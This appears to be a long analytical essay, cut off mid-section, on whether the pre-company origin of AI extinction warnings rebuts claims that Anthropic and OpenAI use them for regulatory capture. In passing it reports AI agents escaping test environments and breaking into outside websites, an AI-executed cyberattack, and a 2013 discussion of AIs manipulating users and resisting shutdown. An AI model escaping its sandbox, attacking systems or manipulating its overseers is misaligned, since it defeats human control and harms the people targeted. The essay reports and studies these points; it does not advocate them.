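# Does the early origin of AI extinction warnings answer the charge that companies use them for regulatory capture?

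## The capture charge and the answer from history

Several of the companies that build the most advanced artificial intelligence (AI) also warn that it could kill everyone or leave humans without control over their future. Critics suspect that the companies benefit from these warnings. Defenders answer that the same people gave the warnings years before they had companies that could benefit. The argument began before 2026 and reached a critical point that autumn.

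In September Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) restates its plan in three steps: AI companies give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have; democratic governments and industry together govern the pace of AI; and the United States seeks to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its export controls. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, committed his company to working with outside evaluators within a day.

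David Sacks, a venture capitalist who co-chairs President Trump's council of science advisers and was the White House "AI czar" until that spring, answered almost at once. On 13 September he told Anthropic and OpenAI that they were welcome to slow down, but that they should do it themselves, without an antitrust waiver or a government approval process for new models. If they would not slow down on those terms, he wrote, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture" (quoted in Bolt, 2026, *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff*).

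A month later Scott Alexander, who writes the newsletter Astral Codex Ten, called that suspicion and two related ones "clearly false". He wrote that the leaders now warning about AI gave "the exact same warnings before they had AI companies", and that many did so before they had any job in the field.

Sacks was writing about requests the companies made in September 2026, while Alexander's evidence is mostly about what the same people said a decade or so earlier. Whether the earlier statements are relevant to those requests depends on what critics accuse the companies of, and people use "capture" for at least four different accusations.

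The dispute has practical stakes because the proposals are still under consideration. On 30 November Amodei proposed five principles for a federal law. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* lists what they would require: risk assessments before a company trains or internally deploys an advanced model, independent tests with government power to block unsafe models, evaluators inside the companies, a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model may be used to help build its successor, and safety thresholds that a company must meet before going further. US legislation on AI has largely stalled, but Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, expects that to change when the Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January. Some of them think Amodei's plan is far too weak. Representative Greg Casar and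 Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI "too powerful for humans to control".

### Terms

An existential risk is a risk that humanity will go extinct, or survive but permanently lose control over its future. Alexander cites a survey of 1,580 AI researchers that used nearly the same idea, "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Neither mass unemployment nor a large cyberattack would count. This matters for the evidence because company leaders warn of all these things and their critics tend to answer them together. According to Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), Sacks was referring to a pronouncement about white-collar jobs when he complained in May 2025 that Anthropic was chasing headlines. A company could exaggerate its forecasts about jobs and still be careful in its claims about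 extinction, or the other way round.

A frontier company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, is one that trains the most capable AI systems. Nvidia is a rich AI company but not a frontier company, because it makes the chips those systems run on. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told Trump in September that he too saw excessive alarmism about AI. The AI industry therefore does not have a single view of the warnings, and it probably does not have a single interest in them either.

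Regulatory capture happens when an industry, through its own efforts, turns regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. The standard case is an agency that comes to serve the firms it oversees. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), an opinion column supporting Sacks, gives the example of the Civil Aeronautics Board, which used to license American airlines and in 40 years never let a new carrier onto the main routes. The federal approval body for AI that Sacks objects to does not exist yet, so any capture would have to happen while legislators write the rules. The definition covers this too, but only if the firms did something to bring the result about. If frightened politicians passed a bad law with no push from the companies, it would not be capture even if it happened to favour them.

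People use an idea instrumentally when they stress, time or shape it for the gain it brings, whether or not they believe it. For example, a company that sells burglar alarms might double its advertising in the week after a break-in on the street. Burglary is a real danger and the owner may well worry about it, but he still timed the advertising to sell more alarms.

In this report, the capture charge is the claim that companies use warnings of AI catastrophe to win favourable regulation. The origin reply is that the warnings predate the companies and so cannot be a company tactic. Alexander gives this reply on behalf of the company leaders, and Amodei gives it for himself when he dates his work on AI's risks to 2016, well before Anthropic existed.

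### Four allegations

People who say "capture" may mean any of the following:

- Invention: the companies made the idea up.
- Insincerity: their leaders do not believe it.
- Opportunism: sincere or not, they stress, time and shape the warnings because it pays.
- Effect: policy ends up serving the companies, whatever anyone intended.

Invention is the crudest of these, and some people believe it. In September 2026 a researcher named Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a public warning about the AI race, and a wave of hostile posts followed. Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, says their core claim was that concern about AI safety has no basis in reality and is part of a "psyop" (a covert campaign to manipulate opinion), perhaps run for the big technology companies. Johnston attacks this claim and says industry insiders are among those who spread it. Trump has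 also alleged invention, calling talk of risks to humanity a "hoax", but he says its purpose is to help China, so his allegation is not part of the capture charge.

The nearest example of a charge of insincerity again comes from Sacks. Asianet Newsable's *Former Trump Adviser Tells Anthropic CEO To 'Step Aside'* reports that he told CBS News he could not see why Amodei would run a frontier AI company while expecting the technology to end humanity. Sacks does not quite call Amodei a liar, but he leaves the listener to infer that Amodei doesn't believe the warning, because he would stop building if he did. The weak premise is that a believer would stop. Amodei's stated reason for founding a company is that others will build powerful AI anyway, and that a careful developer can pull them towards safer practice. That reason may be mistaken, or convenient, but somebody who holds it can fear the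 technology and build it without contradiction. Sacks's remark could also mean that Amodei is sincere but unfit for the job, since Sacks went on to say that he should explain how to make AI safe or let someone else lead.

A company can time a sincere warning for its own advantage. The Associated Press report *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety*, published in the Los Angeles Times, notes that the two companies raised alarms in the same weeks that both were preparing to sell shares to the public. Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the research firm PitchBook, told the AP that the calls for caution seem meant to win over investors before the share offerings and the midterm elections. Anthropic replied that it has called for regulation for several years. The timing alone is weak evidence of opportunism, because AI agents from leading companies had escaped their test environments and broken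 into outside websites in the summer of 2026, and a sincerely worried company might also have chosen to speak up that September.

Max von Thun, of the Open Markets Institute Europe, separates this allegation from the charge of insincerity. He told Tom's Hardware, for its article *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, that many of the views people voice about AI safety are "very genuinely held", but that commercial considerations also matter a great deal. OpenAI and Anthropic spend enormous sums and have little protection against cheaper rivals. On his account, the belief and the commercial interest coincide.

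A safety rule can have the effect of favoring large companies even if everyone who wrote it cared only about safety. The Townhall column makes the plainest case, arguing that every firm pays roughly the same for an audit, so a large company can absorb the cost and a startup cannot. An audit that costs, say, five million dollars would be a minor expense for a company that takes in billions, but it could bankrupt a startup with ten million in the bank. Whether a rule has this effect depends on its details, especially who has to pay. A law that applies only to the largest models would spare most startups the audit.

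Matthew Petti makes a similar charge in Reason's *The 'AI safety' movement is making AI less safe* (2026). He argues that fear of superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) leads to decisions that leave the industry "more consolidated", which can happen without anyone plotting it.

### How the allegations come apart

Sacks has used "regulatory capture" to make two different claims. In October 2025, as Fortune (2025) reported, he accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fearmongering", which is a claim about the company's intent. In March 2026 he allowed that Anthropic might be acting from ideology and not from a wish to freeze out competitors, according to MRC Free Speech America (2026), but he still objected to its proposals. In August 2026 he said of a proposed testing body that "it will become pure regulatory capture", a forecast that could come true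 even if everyone involved meant well. These positions are consistent, but evidence against the first claim would not refute the forecast, and the shared phrase makes that easy to miss.

Alexander instead sorts the suspicions by what the companies supposedly gain. They might want to advertise their products as powerful, draw attention away from present harms, or get rules that shut out competitors. The same motive can appear in more than one of the four allegations. For example, a critic who suspects distraction could say that the companies made up the extinction risk to keep data centres out of the news, which would be an allegation of invention. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, makes a much more modest claim in the Associated Press report. She says that people are once again talking about existential risk while giving less priority to dangers that already exist,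 such as military systems that kill people now. Her complaint would hold even if every warning were honest and decades old.

The four are not fully independent. Somebody who invents a danger to sell a product presumably does not believe in it, at least at first, so proof of invention would largely establish insincerity. Insincerity is much weaker evidence of invention, since an executive can repeat an old idea that he neither invented nor believes. He can also believe it completely and still delay the announcement until it helps the company financially. A thoroughly cynical campaign can fail, so opportunism does not establish an effect on policy. As of November 2026, Congress had not created a federal approval regime, so the effect Sacks predicts from one remained a prediction.

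All four can also be true of a danger that is real, and all four can be false of one that is imaginary.

### "Invented" and "used"

Katja Grace, a researcher who co-founded AI Impacts, a project that studies the future of AI, answered the allegation of invention in a post on her newsletter, worldspiritsockpuppet, titled *AI risk was not invented by AI CEOs to hype their companies*. She writes that she knows the chief executives did not invent the idea because she was among the people worrying about it by 2009, before any of the prominent AI companies existed. An unnamed reader commented under the post, distinguishing between inventing the idea and using it. The reader wrote "Obviously not" about whether anyone did "invent" the idea for hype, but "I can't immediately say no!" about whether anyone is "using" it for that.

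The reader accepts everything Grace set out to prove but remains suspicious. A longer comment on the same page gives a possible reason for this suspicion. Its writer observes that talk of danger does not sound self-serving but implies that AI will be a very big thing and well worth the investment. If the subject only harmed the industry, one would expect most chief executives to dismiss it, but the heads of the three big laboratories do not.

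The same writer then gives reasons to distrust that inference. People who think AI will be enormous are more likely to found AI companies, so a founder's alarm may come from the same belief that led him to start the company. Executives may talk about risk because they want to hire researchers who worry about it, or because they know enough about the technology to be worried themselves. Talk that led to an actual pause would also hurt them badly, though the writer thought a pause unlikely. The writer doesn't conclude whether companies use the warnings for regulatory capture, and says that nothing in the comment contradicts Grace.

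The early date refutes the allegation that the companies invented the fear. OpenAI began in 2015 and Anthropic in 2021, and Grace was already arguing about it in 2009. Does the early date also refute the other three allegations: that the companies' leaders do not believe the warnings now, that they stress and time them because doing so benefits the companies, and that the resulting policy will serve the companies whatever anyone believes?

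## The case that an early origin answers the charge

People wrote about machines beyond human control decades before anyone could sell one. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the British mathematician I. J. Good reasoned that a machine cleverer than any person could design machines better than itself. Good (1966) wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, if it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Eliezer Yudkowsky, who worked on controlling such machines at a small nonprofit, said in 2013 that he had little hope of rescuing a project already about to destroy the world, so its builders would have to design for safety from the start (Open Philanthropy, *A conversation about MIRI strategy*, 2014). According to The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015), the Oxford philosopher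 Nick Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* (2014) that true AI might be more dangerous than any earlier technology, including nuclear weapons.

The early origin of the warnings does not answer the charge by itself, because a company can adopt an old idea as easily as a new one. Defenders also need to show that the people who now give the warnings were worried before they could profit from saying so.

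### Who was worried, and when

Katja Grace's chronology on worldspiritsockpuppet gives a sense of how small the group worried about AI was at first. In 2008 Grace, who had until then favoured causes such as climate change, tried to contact Yudkowsky to ask why his plan of worrying about AI was a good one. In 2009, the year before DeepMind began, she stayed for a few months with people who shared his worry. She was still not very convinced and argued a lot with a handful of them. By her count, about twenty of them lived in the South Bay, at the southern end of San Francisco Bay, and many more commented on the relevant blogs.

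In 2014 Grace joined the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the nonprofit where Yudkowsky worked. Most people around her thought the dangers were at least a decade away, and they disagreed about whether it was futile to start work so early. She studied the physicist Leó Szilárd, who had worried early about nuclear weapons, to see whether such efforts are worth making. In 2016 she led the first Expert Survey on Progress in AI. The median respondent gave a 5% chance to an outcome that was "Extremely Bad (e.g., human extinction)".

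This is the recollection of somebody who still works on AI risk, but she is unlikely to have got the order of events badly wrong, and the sums of money involved fit her account. GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015) puts the annual budgets of MIRI and of Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute at about $1 million each. MIRI did rely on donations for its work to prevent a disaster, so it had some interest in people fearing that disaster. Yudkowsky said in the 2013 conversation that finding money for researchers was part of his strategy. So "nothing to sell" is slightly too generous even to the early worriers. But needing donations gave them no reason to want rules for an industry that hardly existed.

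David Krueger, an AI researcher, cited the same history before a Canadian parliamentary committee. According to the record on openparliament.ca, he called the story that extinction talk is a corporate publicity stunt "demonstrably false", because the concerns go back decades and he had been in the field much longer than OpenAI or Anthropic had existed. But he acknowledged that chief executives may sometimes exaggerate to hype their products, and he listed the desire to make "tons of money" among their reasons for building AI.

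None of this is much evidence about the executives. The documents Scott Alexander collected on Astral Codex Ten are more relevant to them, though some are stronger evidence than others.

Sam Altman's early warning is the clearest. In February 2015, ten months before OpenAI began, he wrote in *Machine intelligence, part 1* that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He thought an engineered virus was more certain to happen but less likely to kill everyone. A machine pursuing some other goal might need resources that people use, and wipe people out without malice, much as we wash bacteria off our hands. He recommended Bostrom's book and said that surviving such a machine "may not be possible". In the companion post, which Alexander quotes, Altman asked the US government and all others to regulate the development of such machines,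 ideally in a way that would "slow down the bad guys and speed up the good guys".

These are recognisably the warnings of 2026. But Altman ran Y Combinator, a firm that invests in start-ups, so he was not a disinterested scholar. Galef (2015), in *Sam Altman Investing in 'AI Safety Research'*, relays an interview from that June in which Altman said he had recently invested in a company doing such research. In the same interview he said that AI would probably lead to the end of the world, "but in the meantime, there'll be great companies". Alexander notes that some people take this as a joke. Even if it was one, it mentions the danger and the business opportunity together, before OpenAI existed, so it supports the origin reply less than the February post does.

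Elon Musk, who now runs an AI company too, said in 2014 that with AI "we are summoning the demon". He called it "our biggest existential threat" and was inclined to think there should be some regulatory oversight, national and perhaps international. He then gave $10 million to the cause through the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that was to pass the money on to researchers, according to GiveWell's page. That was enough to run both MIRI and Bostrom's institute for about five years. But it was a small sum for Musk, so the gift is better evidence that he cared somewhat than that he cared a great deal.

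Alexander oversells one early record, Dario Amodei's. In October 2013 Amodei, then a post-doctoral researcher in biophysics at Stanford, joined Yudkowsky and three others to discuss MIRI's strategy: Luke Muehlhauser, who ran MIRI; Jacob Steinhardt, a graduate student in computer science; and Holden Karnofsky, who co-ran the charity evaluator GiveWell. In MIRI's summary of their disagreements (MIRI, 2014), Amodei took the more hopeful side on every technical point where his name appears.

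One of Yudkowsky's examples was an AI that makes people happy, and for a long time can do so only by making them smile. Once it is powerful enough to produce smiles directly, it fills the universe with smiley faces. Amodei called this "a very strangely written AI". He argued that it would need a detailed model of what makes people happy to make them smile, so he found it odd that its programmers would give it such a brittle goal. Yudkowsky replied that the AI would understand the difference between smiles and happiness, but its programmers would have misunderstood what it was doing. Amodei also suggested that many AIs capable of ending the world would first make some disabling mistake about how the world works, and so would never threaten anybody.

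Still, Amodei took the subject seriously. He said an AI would seem dangerous to him if its plans included the reactions of the people it was talking to. He proposed limiting how many rounds of feedback it could have with them before its designers changed it, and keeping its stored memory small so that it had less scope to manipulate anyone. When Yudkowsky imagined an AI predicting that tiny machines would consume the Earth if somebody turned it off, Amodei's answer was to turn it off anyway.

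Alexander's phrase "exact same warnings" therefore fits Altman in 2015 much better than Amodei in 2013. The transcript shows that Amodei cared about dangerous AI when he had no job in the industry. His doubts make it harder to think that he was posing, since a man who wanted a reputation for foresight probably wouldn't spend a meeting telling the leading proponent of the warnings that his examples were implausible. But they also leave a gap between what he thought then and what he says now, and a critic may fairly ask what changed his mind. Alexander fills part of the gap with statements Amodei made while working at OpenAI.

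### From an early record to a sincere speaker

The origin reply, put as carefully as possible, runs like this:

1. Someone who warned of extinction before he had a company to promote probably believed what he said.
2. If he has gone on saying it, he probably still believes it.
3. A person who believes it would warn people and ask for rules whether or not he had come to run a company.
4. The company's interests therefore add nothing to the explanation of why he warns.

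The argument for sincerity is easiest to check with numbers, which here are purely illustrative. Imagine 200 executives who warn about AI today. A hundred of them mean it, and a hundred say it only for strategic reasons. Suppose that 60% of the sincere ones also gave warnings before they had companies, since people with a strong belief tend to mention it. Of the strategic ones, only 10% did, since they had little reason to. If we then learn that a particular executive has an early record, he must be one of 60 sincere people or one of 10 strategic people, and the chance that he is sincere has gone from 50% to about 86%:

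(0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.30 / 0.35 ≈ 0.86

The increase comes entirely from the ratio of 0.6 to 0.1. If strategic speakers were just as likely as sincere ones to have an early record, the record would not be evidence either way. So the argument depends on how unlikely an insincere person would have been to give the warning at that date.

A strategic warning would have been very odd in 2009, when there was nothing to gain from the other nineteen people in the South Bay. A Stanford biophysicist had little to gain in 2013 either. Altman's case is less clear, because someone planning to start an AI laboratory in 2015 might have posted publicly about the danger to attract researchers who worried about safety. If we therefore raise the strategic figure from 0.1 to 0.3, the chance that he is sincere falls from 86% to 67%. The early record still counts in his favour, but much less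 than Alexander's "clearly false" suggests.

The example also treats a person's beliefs as permanent. A record from 2015 is evidence of what someone believed then, and it is evidence of what they believe now only to the extent that people keep their beliefs. They often do, but becoming very rich from a technology can change how somebody thinks about it.

### Why sincerity leaves opportunism open

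Suppose that 40 of the same hundred sincere executives will later exploit the idea, by stressing it or timing it for their companies' benefit. There is no obvious reason why those 40 would have given early warnings more or less often than the other 60, because the temptation came later, with the company. If 60% of each group gave early warnings, then 24 of the 40 and 36 of the other 60 have an early record. So 24 of the 60 sincere executives with an early record go on to exploit the idea, which is 40%, the same proportion as among all hundred.

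An early record does have some bearing on opportunism. Purely strategic speakers use the idea for gain by definition, so 140 of the whole group of 200 exploit it, or 70%. Among the 70 with an early record, 34 do, or about 49%. Somebody who suspects every executive equally should therefore suspect those with an early record less, but only because a smaller share of them are purely strategic. Critics who already grant that Amodei or Altman is sincere, as Max von Thun does of many people who voice these views, have no reason to change their estimate.

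The two rates may not be equal, and either one could be higher. People who worried about AI in 2009, when it brought them no status, may be unusually scrupulous. Or they may have believed for so long that everyone could die that a little exaggeration seems worth it. The second possibility has some support from inside the movement. *What just happened?*, an essay subtitled *Pragmatism and Pessimization*, describes a large group of people who accepted arguments from good consequences about how to make advanced AI go well, and says they were committed to "almost never calling out misuse of those arguments". This is one insider's complaint, and it doesn't give a rate. Equal rates seem the fairest starting point until there is better evidence.

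The early record is also limited as evidence because Alexander's documents concern only three men. A frontier company also has investors, lobbyists and communications staff, most of whom arrived long after 2015, and some of them decide when a warning goes out and how it is worded. A founder can be sincere even if these people are quite calculating in how they use the warnings.

### The defenders' answer: drop the idle motive

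Defenders can answer the charge of opportunism by arguing that a motive should be dropped if it explains nothing further. This is a better reply than just repeating that the warnings came early.

A doctor who has warned people for ten years that smoking will kill them opens a clinic to help them stop. Her warnings now bring in patients, but she gave them long before she had a clinic. Her belief was already enough reason to expect her to keep giving them, so we have no grounds for concluding that she is also doing it for the money.

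If an early date protects the warnings from suspicion, it also gives some protection to the executives' general wish for regulation. Critics find the requests for government action more suspicious than the warnings, but those requests are old too. Musk wanted oversight in 2014 and Altman wanted regulation in February 2015. In the 2013 conversation, Karnofsky pointed to past cases in which people had agreed to hold back a dangerous technology until they were ready, and said the government had often taken control of it. He thought it was not that hard to get powerful people to support caution once someone had told them a technology had military implications. Amodei, who was in the room, mostly agreed that the authorities could take such dangers seriously.

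I think this is the defenders' best argument, and it rightly shifts the burden of proof to the critics. They now need to find something the company did that a sincerely worried person probably wouldn't have done, because showing that a warning helps the company is no longer enough.

The argument does not prove that the second motive is absent. A man may visit his rich aunt every Sunday both because he is fond of her and because of her will. If fondness alone would have brought him, we cannot tell from his visits whether he also thinks about the will.

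The early requests were also very general. In his post, Altman favoured "some regulation" but did not say which companies should pay for tests, or when a new model should have to wait. The doctor's ten years of warnings explain why she supports a campaign against smoking, but they would not explain why she supported a law that let only existing clinics sell nicotine patches. Altman's phrase about speeding up the good guys is a harder case. A person who feared AI would naturally want careful developers to build it first, and a person who was about to found a company would naturally count himself among them. Belief and self-interest could each explain the phrase, so we cannot use it to tell them apart.

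### The money behind the early movement

This argument assumes that the people who raised the alarm early were independent of the industry, which Anthropic's critics dispute. *Anthropic's Dario Amodei*, a Hot Air opinion piece of 1 December 2026, calls the company "the creature of a movement" and, two sentences later, calls the AI safety industry a creature of Amodei and his associates. Erick Erickson puts the claim more simply in his Townhall column, writing that the people who own Anthropic "also fund the movement demanding that Anthropic be regulated". If the people who gave the warnings and the people who built the companies were always the same, the fact that the warnings came first shows much less than it seems to.

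Some of the ties are old. Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, gave money to the Singularity Institute, now called MIRI. According to long-standing press accounts, he was also an early investor in DeepMind, as were Musk and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who supported work on AI risk. If those accounts are right and an investment counts as a business venture, Alexander is mistaken to say that Musk had no business ventures in AI when he spoke of summoning the demon. The investment would mean that Musk was not an outsider, but it would not make him insincere, since a worried man might buy a stake to keep watch on the company.

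The ties to Anthropic are better documented, though the columns sometimes get them wrong. Anthropic (2021) announced on 28 May 2021 that Tallinn had led its first funding round, which raised $124 million. It listed Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, among the other participants. AI Business' *Eleven OpenAI Employees Break Off to Establish Anthropic, Raise $124 Million* (2021) gave the same account five days later. Erickson wrongly writes that Moskovitz led the round. He says that he had Anthropic's Claude write the column and made only a few edits.

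Correcting the name barely weakens his argument, because Tallinn is at least as good an example as Moskovitz. According to Erickson, the Survival and Flourishing Fund directs Tallinn's giving, and money has gone through it to groups whose leaders were the first to spread Jacob Coxon's resignation post. So Tallinn, who led Anthropic's first funding round, does fund part of the movement. Moskovitz, who had a smaller role in that round, has spent more than $1 billion on AI safety advocacy, also according to Erickson.

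Sam Bankman-Fried, then head of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, led the next round, according to Anthropic. Tallinn took part again, along with two of Bankman-Fried's colleagues, Caroline Ellison and Nishad Singh. The Hot Air columnist writes that Bankman-Fried "ran Anthropic's fundraising in one round", which makes him sound like an officer of the company. A lead investor normally puts in a large share of the money and negotiates the terms, but doesn't run the company's fundraising.

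Open Philanthropy, the grant-making organisation that Karnofsky co-founded and Moskovitz's fortune largely funded, also belongs on the list. In 2017 it granted OpenAI $30 million, and Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board. OpenAI was still a nonprofit, so the grant brought influence over the laboratory but no shares in it. Buying stock elsewhere would have been a better way to profit from AI. Moskovitz's investment in the Anthropic round did carry a financial return, so it should be counted separately from the OpenAI grant.

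### The people who moved across

Staff links go back just as far. MIRI's *Existential Risk Strategy Conversation with Holden Karnofsky* summarises a January 2014 discussion with Karnofsky, who had already held three published conversations with MIRI. According to The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei, Dario's sister. Karnofsky and Dario, who now runs Anthropic, were two of the five people who met in October 2013 to argue about how to stop AI from destroying the world.

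Anthropic's founders had also worked on AI safety before they started the company. Anthropic's announcement lists "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", which Amodei co-wrote, among its team's earlier research. AI Business counted at least eleven people who had left OpenAI for the new company.

The American Conservative also points to METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems and that Amodei has named as a suitable outside evaluator. METR says that it takes no money from AI companies. The magazine replies that part of its funding comes from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder, Karnofsky, later took a job at Anthropic. Readers should know about this connection when METR is described as independent, but it does not put Anthropic in charge of METR. It falls well short of the Hot Air columnist's claim that Anthropic and its circle directly control all the institutions on which the proposed rules would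 rely. Some evaluators also come from outside the movement. The American Conservative itself reports that Anthropic has hired Accenture, a large consulting firm, for $1 billion over five years, although Accenture has a commercial reason to please its client.

### Two readings of the ties

The charitable reading is that the companies were built by people who already believed AI would be enormous. That belief led some of them both to fear AI and to build it, as a commenter under Grace's post suggested. They met at the same conferences, in some cases married one another, and put money into what they believed in. Good is quoted in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's* as saying that "the survival of man depends on" building an ultra-intelligent machine early. He wanted to build the machine even though he worried about controlling it, and he had no financial stake in it.

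On this reading, events followed the expected order. Small groups with tiny budgets came first, then donations, then laboratories founded or funded by people from those groups. One would also expect quarrels. Alexander attacked OpenAI in the month it launched, when Musk and Altman were its co-chairs, which he would be unlikely to do to a business partner. Slate Star Codex's *Should AI Be Open?* (2015) imagines a world in which nuclear weapons are as easy to build as a Model T and the slightest construction error blows up a hemisphere. Elites who fear that a single country will monopolise the weapons post instructions to every household, and within a week both hemispheres are destroyed.

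The hostile reading is that the movement and the industry now share an interest, whatever their members felt at the start. People who gave money to prevent a catastrophe also hold shares in a company that, according to the Hot Air columnist, has just gone public at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. They also have friends and relatives on its staff. These ties can affect which dangers they stress and whom they criticise, even if no one conspires.

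Some of the best evidence for this comes from people in the movement. *What just happened?* describes the movement's "lack of criticism of AGI companies until recently" and names Alexander's attack on OpenAI as one of very few exceptions. In the discussion below Akash's *Scott Alexander reacts to OpenAI's latest post*, one commenter says that the AI safety community "has created the AGI race", and another says that its members may have to set aside their "all-too-close ties to the AI industry". These are the opinions of a few people, but none of them has an obvious wish to help David Sacks.

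The dates suggest that both readings are partly right. The friendly reading is plainly better for 2009. Twenty people arguing in the South Bay had no common interest with frontier companies, because none existed. The claim that Amodei and his associates created the movement reverses the order of events, since he came to MIRI in 2013 as a visitor and a sceptic. The hostile reading gets steadily stronger from the first investments in DeepMind onwards. By 2021, a few of the movement's main funders were also part-owners of a company that might benefit from the rules the movement wanted.

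Shared ownership gives the movement a motive to favor Anthropic. To show that this motive has affected its positions, a critic would need a case where the movement backed a rule that helped Anthropic over one that would have made people safer, and the columns do not contain one. But the ties do make the number of groups supporting a proposal a less reliable guide to its merits. If Anthropic proposes a testing regime, a group that Tallinn funds applauds it, and an evaluator with money from Open Philanthropy offers to run the tests, a legislator has not heard three independent opinions.

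## The case that the charge is about present use

Careful critics can accept every date in Scott Alexander's collection and still suspect the companies. Their complaint is about what the companies do with the warnings today, so it matters little to them who gave the warnings first.

The clearest example is Kayser-Bril (2026), *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*. Kayser-Bril, head of journalism at AlgorithmWatch, which reports on automated decision-making in Europe, recalls that American cigarette executives met in a New York hotel in December 1953 to agree on their answer to the science. He considers whether AI executives held a similar secret meeting in the spring of 2023, but thinks it more likely that they "saw the power of the 'existential risk' narrative and pushed ahead". This wording implies that the narrative already existed, as does his remark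 that the executives lean on images from *The Terminator* (1984) and *The Matrix* (1999). He therefore accuses the companies of exploiting the narrative, not of inventing it.

Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary*, trace the worry about uncontrollable AI to mid-twentieth-century problems in control theory. They also list ways that talk of existential risk benefits technology companies. They report that some researchers who study present harms want people who raise this worry to admit the benefit, whether or not the worry is valid.

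David Sacks also concedes a good deal. According to Freedom Bunker, he said in May 2025 that an AI growing beyond human control was among the "legitimate things to worry about", though he thought people were hyping it far past the evidence. In August 2026 he called Amodei's latest proposal a repackaging of "what Dario has always wanted". Sacks therefore sees Amodei's wish for regulation as long-standing, and holds that against him.

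Some versions of the charge are less careful. *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* (Albergotti, 2025) summarised the core of Sacks's attack that October as the claim that talk of AI safety is "a mere commercial tactic". The early record refutes that claim, but the weaker claim that such talk is partly a commercial tactic is much harder to refute.

A company whose warning is old and sincere can still benefit in all three ways Alexander listed: shutting out rivals, distracting from present harms, and advertising.

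### Keeping rivals out

Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist whose firm invests in start-ups, made this argument in his June 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*. He wrote that the heads of AI companies stood to make more money if new rules protected a few approved sellers from start-ups and open-source competitors. He acknowledged that other supporters of such rules were true believers.

Sacks made the same argument from inside the government. On 13 October 2025, Jack Clark, Anthropic's co-founder and head of policy, shared an essay called "Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear". It argues that too many people are pretending AI cannot threaten humanity, according to Axios' *New AI battle* (2025). Clark called AI "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine", according to Quartz's *Tensions are brewing between Anthropic and the White House over AI regulation*.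 The next day, Sacks replied by accusing Anthropic of a capture strategy based on fear. He added that the company was "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem", according to Pietsch (2025), in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*.

Sacks described the steps more fully in August 2026. He said that Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, were behind a plan for a testing body modelled on FINRA, the private organisation that polices American stockbrokers. He called the claim that this was self-regulation "a total fig leaf", because the body would report to the government and approve models before release. He named the proposed body a "DMV for AI", after the state offices where Americans queue for driving licences. *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’* (Kahn, 2026) sums up the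 rest of the theory: Anthropic uses fear to persuade the government to adopt strict rules that only Anthropic can easily follow, which eliminates competition from start-ups and open-source models.

The approval queue would hold up Anthropic's models too, so the theory holds only if the wait hurts rivals more. Economists call this raising rivals' costs. If approval takes six months, a company with a popular model on the market can keep selling it in the meantime. A start-up with no approved product and enough money for eight months would have two months left to find customers.

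Yann LeCun is more worried about open models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, than about start-ups. In November 2025 Anthropic reported a cyberattack that AI had carried out with almost no human oversight, and blamed a group backed by the Chinese state. The targets included technology firms, banks and government agencies, and a handful of the intrusions reached sensitive internal systems, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Unveils AI-Driven Online Espionage Plot, But Meta's AI Expert Disagrees*. Senator Chris Murphy then called for tougher regulation, according to The Decoder's *LeCun accuses Anthropic of exploiting AI cyberattack fears for regulatory capture*. LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, answered, "You're being played by people who want regulatory capture." He said they were using dubious studies to scare everyone "so that open-source models are regulated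 out of existence".

This accusation is wider than the capture charge because it covers spying, which is not an existential risk, and any other alarm that could lead to rules against open models. In Anthropic's July 2026 post on open models, Amodei himself says that developers find it very hard to put guardrails on an open model or monitor its use, and that they cannot withdraw it after release. Rules that demand these things could therefore hurt open developers. For example, Anthropic could obey a law that required every developer to watch for misuse and switch off dangerous models, but Meta could not do so for its open models.

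The Townhall column that supports Sacks names Meta as the competitor most exposed. It puts Meta's open models about four months behind the best closed ones and says they will catch up unless Washington prevents it. Wilcox (2026) made a similar case in *Claude’s cultish creators see AI doom* after Anthropic sold shares to the public. He argues that Anthropic's business depends on closed, expensive models and that free ones are the greatest threat to it.

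### Drawing attention away from present harms

Tobacco companies responded to evidence of harm by asking for more evidence. Kayser-Bril argues that AI companies instead fill the discussion with harms that might happen later.

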